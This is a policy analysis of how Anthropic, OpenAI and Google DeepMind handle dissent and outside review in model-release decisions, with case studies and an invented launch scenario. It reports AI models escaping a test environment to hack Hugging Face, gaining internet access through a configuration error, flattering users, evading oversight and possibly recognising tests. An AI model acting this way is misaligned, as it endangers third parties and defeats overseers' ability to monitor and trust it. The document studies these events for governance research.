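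GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, analysed the February rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the Risk Reports for making the company more transparent but cautioned that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic has since begun to bring in outsiders earlier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company now works with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could hear about a plan while it is still easy to change. Version 3.4 does not give them a place in the decision, so their influence will depend on whether executives listen.

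### OpenAI's advisory group

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is both the main critic and the main adviser. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

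This is the expert approach, because the leadership receives one recommendation and no one has to attack it. The group may well be critical of a product team's proposal, and its members probably disagree quite often because they come from different departments. But if they settle their differences before they write to the leadership, the leadership may hear only the compromise. As in a hidden profile, it could then miss a crucial fact that only one member knew.

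OpenAI's framework has two levels of concern. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The framework therefore covers some scaling decisions as well as releases, although a company cannot always tell in advance that a training run will produce a Critical model. Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.

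In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the older document "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only when a model might get around human oversight.

Before going ahead with a model, OpenAI has to write down why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This is very useful to a critic, who can check whether any of those conditions have been met, and everyone knows in advance what would reopen the decision. The document draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and on outside experts "as available and appropriate", so OpenAI can decide to leave the experts out. The people who want to launch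 could also choose conditions that are unlikely ever to be met.

OpenAI sometimes puts the burden of proof on the side that wants to continue. It has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a similar rule for alerts about models in training or testing. If a monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. NASA placed the opposite burden on its engineers over Columbia.

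The 30-minute rule works because the question is narrow and a pause does little harm compared with a break-in. Launch decisions have no equivalent rule. Leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation not to release a model, even when the group has failed to establish that the model is safe.

### The revision that OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dates from 2023, and models were starting to reach levels that had been hypothetical when the company wrote it. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify Astra. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, internal use and release, but it does not appear to have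 issued a revised framework by early December.

The revision may not change who decides. In August the company said it wanted the revision to bring together its new safeguards for monitoring, alignment and security, and to reflect what future models can do. It did not mention giving the Safety Advisory Group more power or adding a critic.

It is also unclear who now does the work that the group's advice depends on. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the company had spread the team's members across other departments, they might understand each product better, but they would depend more on the managers whose plans they assess.

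### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff test models for "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and the model cannot be generally released until a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. That version also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

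The people who check the argument therefore also make the decision, so they cannot ignore their own criticism. But senior managers have little time to look for flaws in a long technical document, and they may share the company's reasons for wanting to launch. In devil's advocacy, someone else looks for the flaws first, so the decision-makers can compare a serious argument for the plan with a serious argument against it.

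### Why none of the rules asks for a second plan

All three developers organise their rules around thresholds. They ask whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and, if it has, whether the safeguards are good enough. A critic can help answer both questions, but neither requires comparing one plan with another.

This can miss a safer option. Suppose a company accepts a launch if the chance of serious harm is below 1%. Its specialists put the chance at 0.8% for releasing the flaw-finding model to all customers at once, and at 0.2% for giving it to software maintainers two months before everyone else. Both plans pass. If the executives consider only the first, they can approve it in good faith without learning that a two-month delay would remove three quarters of the risk. If they compared the two, they might still prefer the quicker launch, but they would know how much more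 risk it carried.

Developers sometimes consider alternatives even when their rules don't require it, as Anthropic did when it restricted the release of Mythos Preview. Published rules are a minimum, and a company may have good reasons to keep them short. But if the rules don't require comparing alternatives, executives can skip the comparison when they are in a hurry, and nobody outside the company can tell whether they did.

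Anthropic could add a counterplan quite easily, because its August report already divides the argument about models acting against the company's wishes into eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment of an unknown kind, present across all situations, is "very unlikely". Another is that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. A second subgroup could reverse these claims, as in dialectical inquiry, and build a counterplan on the results.

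### What staff can do if they disagree

Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Before July 2026, all of those staff were entitled to the complete report. The company made the change to protect sensitive information as it grows, which is reasonable, but fewer people can now notice a mistake in the redacted parts.

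Anthropic employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish. The Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer must be available to receive reports, as must a board member if the complaint is about the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person who reported from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. Since Anthropic revised its reporting policy in early 2026, employees can also ask informally whether something might be a breach.

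These protections are strong for someone who thinks the company has broken its rules, but they offer less to an engineer who thinks it is about to make a bad decision within the rules, because there is no breach to report. That engineer can comment on the draft Risk Report if asked. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedure, not the quality of decisions. The reviewers could confirm that the company collected internal comments without checking whether any comment affected a decision.

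California's SB 53 has a similar limit. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with the power to act, about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. A security researcher who believes that the flaw-finding model could cause harm on that catastrophic scale would probably be protected, but one who only thinks that a slower launch would be wiser might not be.

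The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing ordinary disagreement. It is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and following it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks companies to assign different people to manage a risk, oversee it, and independently check that the controls work. It also asks for a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions and risk assessors are independent enough to avoid bias. It lists possible signs of such a culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use.

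Neither the Californian law nor the European code requires a developer to appoint a critic or write a counterplan. A company could satisfy the code's provision on openness to challenge with devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry, or an ordinary meeting where anyone is free to object.

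## What has happened when reviewers or staff objected?

Objections at AI companies have mostly changed documents and review procedures, and have rarely changed the decision in dispute. OpenAI has withdrawn an update and paused training, but only after something had visibly gone wrong. In the best-documented cases, none of the objectors could block the decision themselves.

| Decision or document | Who objected | When | What followed |
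|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some of its expert testers | Before the launch | OpenAI launched the update, then withdrew it within days |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run, 2026 | Staff at several AI companies, who wanted slower development in general | Weeks before OpenAI announced a pause | OpenAI put the run on hold, citing a security incident and a model's hacking ability |
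| Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | METR | Weeks after the model's release | Anthropic prepared a revised report, but METR's main objections remained |
| Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Six outside reviewers | Almost a year later | No reported change |

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to launch an updated version of GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests generally looked good and that the small number of users given the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

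The testers had noticed a real fault without identifying it. The update had made the model sycophantic, so it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. The testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI considered whether to hold back an update that had measured well because of a few subjective impressions, and decided to launch.

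The testers' dissent was authentic, since nobody had told them to object, but they could only advise. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

OpenAI gave the good results from users more weight than they deserved. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trial with users relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in that trial because it flattered them. In an invented example, an update has a 20% chance of being sycophantic, and users approve of 90% of sycophantic updates and 80% of sound ones. Their approval then raises the chance of sycophancy slightly, to 22%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones, their unease is much better evidence than the users' approval, and raises the chance from 22% to 46%.

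OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. OpenAI could do this because it ran the model on its own servers.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the trial with users looks good. It also planned tests for sycophancy and, for some launches, an early trial with volunteers. These changes would have helped the testers in April, although they don't give a tester the power to stop a launch. OpenAI published its account on 2 May, four days after it began restoring the old version, so the account has no evidence of whether the company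 kept its promises.

### The August 2026 training pause

OpenAI's next well-known reversal on scaling came on 18 August 2026, when it announced that it had put a planned run of reinforcement learning, its largest yet, on hold. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. It said it had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

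OpenAI probably slowed down mainly because of an incident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and, as Fortune reports, four other services. OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately afterwards. In August it gave the break-in, the evidence of Astra's hacking ability and rapid progress in its own research as reasons for going more slowly, and did not mention criticism.

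After the break-in, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The letter used the word "pacing", which OpenAI employee Jasmine Wang had coined, according to her and two colleagues. OpenAI used the same word in the title of its August announcement, so it had at least picked up the staff's wording, and their argument may have made a pause easier to agree on. But the first restrictions followed the break-in too quickly for the letter to have caused them.

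The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses that it considered most dangerous, and it did not monitor all training and testing in which models used tools. A devil's advocate might have found the gap earlier by asking which runs were unmonitored, although that question looks more obvious in hindsight. Closing the gap was expensive, as OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

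It is less clear whether the run resumed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted on 19 August that OpenAI had given no date for resuming it. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 23 October OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during training. This work probably included the run planned for August, but OpenAI may have redesigned or replaced that run.

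Despite the pause in training, OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the August announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from the company's largest training run to date. A critic who wins an argument about the next model may therefore have no effect on the release of the current one.

OpenAI used a form of organised criticism when it rebuilt its training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Everyone knew the models had been told to attack, but that mattered little because a successful escape proves that a barrier is flawed. Critics of a launch plan can rarely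 prove their objections so directly.

### Reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic has asked for written criticism of its argument that its models are unlikely to sabotage human work. In October 2025 it published a trial report on Claude Opus 4, together with reviews by METR and by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR saw the full text, received written answers and interviewed key employees. METR says it also read a draft of the internal review. The draft was useful evidence, but reading it could also have made METR's review less independent of the internal one.

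The reviewers had good access, but there was no decision for their reviews to influence. Anthropic (2025) explains that the report was not yet "load-bearing" under its policy, because Opus 4 had not reached the level of ability at which the policy requires such a report. Anthropic largely agreed with both reviews and listed some possible improvements in an appendix. It thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but it chose to publish without waiting for consensus. That was probably better than delaying the report until everyone could accept the wording, since readers could judge the objections for themselves.

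The next report concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR was much less satisfied with Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), which covers the March version, makes two major objections.

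METR had two objections to Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. The first was that, in tests of its aims, the model may have recognised that many of the situations were artificial and behaved better because of it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Its main evidence was a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not trust to detect a dangerous new ability.

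These objections applied most strongly to the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR was "uncertain" about that claim but agreed with the report's other three general claims.

METR also found an assumption that the report had not listed. Anthropic argued that the model was unlikely to sabotage research at other AI companies, but that argument assumed that no other major developer was using a Claude model on a large scale. Once somebody has written that assumption down, Anthropic can check it whenever it signs a large customer. This is why an outsider should check the proposers' list of assumptions for omissions.

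METR also changed some of its own opinions. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that people had checked those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then reduced its objection from "significant" to "minor". It dropped another objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. Anthropic also admitted to problems with an experiment on covert sabotage. These probably meant that the model was less skilled at covert sabotage than reported, so METR worried slightly less about the model, but they also made METR slightly more worried about mistakes in the other experiments.

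A quick clarification could not have resolved either major objection, and both were still in METR's review of the March version. METR recommended more research on whether the model recognises tests and hides its reasoning. It did not dispute Anthropic's overall conclusion, so this does not count as a case of a company ignoring a warning against a launch.

METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a reviewer advising before a launch cannot have it, so the same report would have been weaker support for releasing the model than for keeping it on sale. The evidence also covers only harms that would have appeared within weeks, and a model that was patiently undermining safety research might cause no incident for much longer.

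### The attack on DeepMind's safety case

A group of outside specialists went further and tried to show that a system was unsafe. In May 2025 Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests indicated Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

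*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) challenged the first part with examples from outside AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Staff at both companies had access to an important system, and the ordinary checks failed even though nobody had to hide anything. A model with similar access might not need exceptional stealth to cause serious harm.

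This objection is strong because further tests of stealth could not answer it. DeepMind could reply that accidents differ from scheming, since a schemer has to get a harmful change past people who are looking for one. But the safety case relied on ordinary oversight to stop all but the most skilled human saboteurs, and the two accidents suggest that ordinary oversight sometimes misses changes nobody has disguised.

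The reviewers also found the second part weaker than it looked. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. Barrett and colleagues then wrote three "counter-cases", risk cases aimed at important steps in DeepMind's argument. In one, they argued that tests of behaviour cannot establish that a model has no dangerous abilities. In another, they pointed out that AI systems work faster than human employees and can produce more than people can check. In the last, they argued that testing a product is not enough without evidence about how the organisation builds and supervises it.

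All this is close to devil's advocacy, since the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. To avoid influencing one another, each read the safety case alone before the group discussed it. Two members later examined different halves of the argument and criticised each other's work.

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case seem to have had little influence on the company. DeepMind clarified one claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review reports no resulting change to the model or its safeguards. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may have been purely a research exercise. If so, they held it to a stricter standard than it was meant to meet, and some of the documents they found missing may exist inside the company. They praised DeepMind for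 publishing the argument and attributed most of its gaps to the field being immature.

The work took about four person-months, spread over three months. A company that wants this kind of review before a launch would have to start early or pay for a larger team. Barrett and colleagues thought closer contact would have saved time, because they could have quickly rejected the first version and asked for the missing information.

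### Should a company promise to pause?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to stop training models that it could not control. This dispute was about a rule for future decisions rather than a particular model. The commitment was voluntary, so no regulator or outside critic could hold the company to it.

The case for withdrawing it is that a pause by one careful company may not make the world safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the careful company's next model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and each of three rivals' models has a 3% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, that chance falls to 8.7%. But customers and researchers may move to the rivals, who may also take less care once the most cautious company has lost influence. If this raises each rival's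 risk to 3.5%, the total chance rises to 10.1%, which is higher than without the pause. Even a rise from 3% to about 3.3% would cancel the benefit of the pause.

The calculation depends on the company being safer than its rivals, which every developer would like to believe about itself. If all four models carry a 3% risk, one company pausing alone reduces the total risk from 11.5% to 8.7%, and the pause is still worthwhile unless each rival's risk rises to about 4%. The pause might also encourage others to stop, which would strengthen the case for it. Nobody can measure these effects well, so the argument is a reason for a company to be less certain about pausing, but not to conclude that pausing is useless.

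The calculation also leaves out a reason for making a promise, which is that a company may not trust its own judgement later, when a powerful model is nearly ready and a delay would be expensive. A promise it can withdraw as that moment approaches gives very little protection. The best counterargument is that a promise the company no longer believes in may also do harm, because staff will be tempted to conclude that the model falls just short of the danger level. A conditional promise, such as one to pause if a named rival also agrees to pause, would avoid some of the problems on both sides.

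Events since February show that a company can pause without having promised to. OpenAI did so in August, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. Both companies chose when to stop and can choose when to start again, a discretion that a binding promise would remove.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff who object also have to consider their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dispute that followed was about monitoring, outside reviewers and the company's culture, not whether to launch a particular product. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

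In a joint letter, the three urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, to keep its commitment to embed outside safety auditors, and to protect open discussion. They believed the company had punished them for speaking about safety or working with outsiders. OpenAI denied this and told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

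The concern about monitoring had some support. TNW (2026) reported that when Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's had been. OpenAI called this an open research priority, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, objected to reporting on the subject that he considered confused. The company had released the model in the meantime.

Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissals is right. Korbak says he received no details and nothing in writing, while OpenAI has reasons to keep personnel matters and confidential information private. But if an engineer believes Korbak was dismissed for talking frankly to METR, they will be more careful with the next outside reviewer, even if OpenAI's account is true. A company could let an independent person examine the evidence and tell staff whether it supports the stated reasons. That would protect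 confidential details better than a public argument would.

### A biased sample

These cases became public because something failed or because a company or reviewer chose to publish, so successes and false alarms that nobody publicized are missing. Much of the detail also comes from the companies. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is unusually frank about a bad decision, but OpenAI chose what to include.

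None of the cases has a comparison group either. Nobody knows what would have happened in August 2026 without the open letter, or what Anthropic would have written if it had not expected METR to read its report. The most valuable effect of a review may therefore be invisible. The cases can show that something is possible, such as competent testers noticing a fault and losing the argument, but not how often it happens.

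OpenAI could learn more from its own records of testers' comments than outsiders can from all these cases. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o by the time of the sycophancy episode, and expert testers try each new model before launch. OpenAI had some excuse for discounting the "slightly off" remark in April if testers had said the same about all five updates, but the remark was the best warning it had if they had said it only about the sycophantic one.

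## How would each procedure handle one release decision?

In the case below, devil's advocacy leads to fixes to the launch plan and a one-week delay, while dialectical inquiry leads to a different plan and a four-week delay to general release. The case is invented because no developer has published an account of a launch that went through both. It illustrates how the procedures differ, but it is not evidence that either one works.

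The flaw-finding model is now two weeks from launch. The safety team wants to release it to all paying customers, and its report rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence in the safety team's report |
|---|---|
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | It completed a simulated attack on a company network in 20 of 50 attempts, each with a capped computing budget |
| The safeguards will hold | The filters blocked 98% of harmful requests written by amateurs |
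| A rival will release an equal model within three months | The rival's last model was only slightly weaker |
| Defenders will gain more than attackers | In a month's trial, 12 software firms found 300 serious flaws and repaired 45 |

The assumption about the rival is included because it makes waiting look pointless. If attackers will soon have an equally good tool, the company gains little by holding its own back.

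The team bases its argument about the model's ability on a method from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which the Centre for the Governance of AI and Britain's AI Safety Institute designed for hacking risks. The team lists the ways an attacker could use the model, builds a harmless task to represent each one, fixes the test conditions, and links the results to the claim that the risk is acceptable. It concludes that a model that fails 60% of the time against an undefended practice network is unlikely to break into a well-defended real one.

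### Running devil's advocacy

Two security engineers get three days and full access to the test logs. Following a one-page brief, they check all four assumptions, list the most dangerous mistake first, and say what evidence would answer each objection. They may conclude that the launch should go ahead, and they aren't asked to propose another plan.

Their critique starts with the capped budget, because a model that runs out of computing time may fail a task it could have finished. Real testers face the same problem. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the institute's standard hacking tests allow 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The cap lets AISI compare models but understates what they can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in longer exercises, and it thinks performance would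 probably keep improving beyond that.

The engineers then object that skilled attackers could split up a forbidden request to get it past the filters. They accept the safety team's date for the rival but draw the opposite conclusion from it. If the rival is three months away, a launch in two weeks would give attackers the best available tool for about eleven weeks.

Their last objection is that the trial firms left 255 serious flaws unrepaired, and an attacker with the same model could find many of them. Anthropic met this problem when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that open-source maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws they had been told about, and that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. That early figure probably missed some repairs, but Anthropic also described the maintainers as overloaded.

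The safety team has four days to reply. It must accept each objection, reject it with evidence, or run a test. It repeats the simulated attack with forty times the computing budget, and the model now succeeds in 36 of 50 attempts. It also writes 50 split-up requests, and the filters miss 19. The team accepts the two objections it tested. It rejects the objections about the eleven weeks and the unrepaired flaws, arguing that defenders need the model too, but this does not persuade the critics.

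In the revised plan, the filters read whole conversations instead of single messages, and only customers who pass an identity check can have the model write working attack code. The new filters take an extra week to build, so the launch moves from week two to week three. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra.

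This plan is much better than the original, but it does not address the unrepaired flaws. No change to the filters would give defenders time to fix those flaws. The executives read the objection alongside the safety team's answer, but they have no other plan to choose.

### Running dialectical inquiry

If the company had used dialectical inquiry instead, a team of four would have received the same report and reversed its assumptions. The team would have assumed that the tests missed much of the model's ability, that skilled attackers would get past the filters within weeks, and that the rival was at least six months away. It would also have assumed that attackers would gain more than defenders at first, because finding a flaw had become much faster than repairing one.

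After five days it proposes a counterplan. Only 60 vetted organisations that defend important software may use the model for eight weeks from the planned launch date, and then everyone can. Project Glasswing, which began with about 50 partners, is one precedent. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers first.

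The release team attacks the counterplan for leaving out most defenders. This is a serious objection, since Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need access to the most advanced tools. Commey (2026) argues more generally in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that restriction delays only people who have no other route to a similar ability. A government agency or rich criminal group may be able to steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software usually can't.

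Commey assumes, for illustration, that skilled attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders need 1.43. After one year, about 61% of the skilled attackers would have found one, but only 50% of the defenders. Public release would then help a larger share of the defenders than of the skilled attackers. But Commey warns that this comparison is not enough to decide the question, because public release also helps casual attackers, who could not have found a substitute at all.

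The counterplan team replies that attackers have less to do. They need to find a flaw, write an attack and use it, whereas defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, release it and wait for people to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race as a game. Attackers kept their advantage when both sides got the same model at once. Defenders did better when they got the model first than when both sides got it together or the developer kept it from everyone. The game assumes that attackers remain one generation behind while defenders have early access, and it uses ability estimates from a panel of language models, so it supports early access in general more than any particular number of weeks.

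The teams then notice that the counterplan would work whether the rival takes three months or six, because eight weeks is shorter than either. It would fail if the rival arrived within a few weeks, which neither team had considered but is quite possible. About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated corporate attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few attempts, that difference means little.

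### How long a head start do defenders need?

Early access helps a defender only if the repair is in place before attackers get an equal tool and before general release. Commey treats the repair time and the attackers' waiting time as independent and random, with a constant chance of ending each week. The probability that the defender finishes in time is then

P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

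where μ is one divided by the average repair time, λ is one divided by the average wait for an equal tool, and τ is the length of the vetted period. The first part is the chance that the repair comes before the rival tool. The rest is the chance that at least one of them arrives before the vetted period ends. If repairs take six weeks on average, the rival tool takes 13 and the vetted period lasts eight, P is 0.684 × 0.858, or about 59%.

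| Average repair time | Vetted period | Rival tool after 13 weeks on average | Rival tool after 4 weeks on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 43% | 32% |
| 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 59% | 39% |
| 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 66% | 52% |
| 3 weeks | 8 weeks | 78% | 57% |

Halving the repair time helps more than doubling the vetted period, whichever date is right for the rival. The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of short periods because it allows a repair to be ready on the first day. Landolt and colleagues also point out that attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, and can now use this to build an attack within hours. Defenders therefore need time to install repairs as well as write them.

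The table suggests a plan that neither team had proposed, which is to spend money on repairs instead of more weeks of waiting. The teams also agree on how to settle their four disputes:

| Dispute | What the company will do | Result that favours general release |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Repeat the attack test with a larger budget and extra training | Success rate stays below 50% |
| Safeguards | Pay six outside specialists to attack the filters for a week | None of them obtains working attack code |
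| Rival | Watch for a launch, since no test can reveal the date | The rival releases an equal model |
| Defenders | Count repairs during the vetted period | Firms repair at least half of the serious flaws they find |

The extra training follows *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which recommends training a model briefly on worked examples of a dangerous task before concluding that it can't do the task. Without this training, a capable model may fail because the testers prompted it badly, or even because it is hiding what it can do.

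In the written decision, 60 organisations get the model on the original launch date, and the company pays engineers to help them with repairs. General release follows four weeks later if the filters and the repairs pass their tests, or eight weeks later if either fails. If the success rate in the ability test reaches 50%, the general version will not write working attack code. If a rival releases an equally capable model first, the executives will meet within two days to reconsider.

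### What each run found and what it cost

| | Devil's advocacy | Dialectical inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Main discoveries | The capped tests understated the model, and the filters missed split-up requests | Slow repairs hold defenders back more than lack of access, and the rival could arrive within weeks |
| Main omission | A plan that gives defenders a head start | How attackers would get past the filters |
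| Staff and specialists' time | 19 working days | 66 working days, 30 of them by outsiders |
| Executives' time | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| Delay to general release | One week | Four weeks, or eight if a test fails |

The devil's advocates found the fault in the filters within a week because they had to show that something was wrong. The counterplan team could assume that attackers would get through, so it never learned how. The outside specialists may discover the fault later.

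Dialectical inquiry took more than three times as much staff time as devil's advocacy, but most of its delay came from the plan the executives chose. The debate finished before the original launch date.

The case probably exaggerates the difference between the procedures. A good critic might well suggest vetted access without being asked, and Valacich and Schwenk found that criticism can lead groups to consider more alternatives. Both runs also ended in a general release. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer's plans for a model near an intolerable level of risk must include the option of not releasing it. A debate between two launch plans can omit that option.

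### Safety cases and risk cases

Clymer and colleagues proposed a procedure that falls between these two. The developer would write a safety case, outside experts would write a risk case, and whoever approves the deployment would read both. The two sides would answer each other several times and meet in person, much as expert committees advise the US Food and Drug Administration in meetings that are often open to the public. Clymer and colleagues wanted experts to put at least as much effort into the risk case as into the safety case, and suggested that regulators pay for it.

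Their reason was that safety cases often omit an important danger, and a reader who sees only the safety case may not notice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision.

A risk case is more demanding than an ordinary critique because its objections have to be consistent with each other. A devil's advocate could object both that the flaw-finding model is a better hacker than the tests suggest and that it is too unreliable to help defenders. Either could be true, but it is hard to believe both, so someone writing a risk case would have to choose one.

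A risk case requires less than a counterplan, though, because it concerns only whether one system is safe enough for one use. At the end of the trial, the executives would know whether to reject general release, but not whether vetted access would be better. They could find out by asking for a short safety case and a short risk case for each plan. Four documents are a lot to read in two weeks, but much of the evidence would be the same.

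The amount of work is an obstacle. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, says that Anthropic's first sabotage report took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. Much of that time went on practical questions, such as who would notice if the model did something strange and how quickly they would respond. Even before anyone criticised the report, the work revealed a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, and that turned out to matter for two or three of the report's nine routes to disaster. Bowman expects later reports to be faster. An opposing team could probably write a useful risk case in two weeks if it started from an existing report, but not if it had to collect all this information itself.

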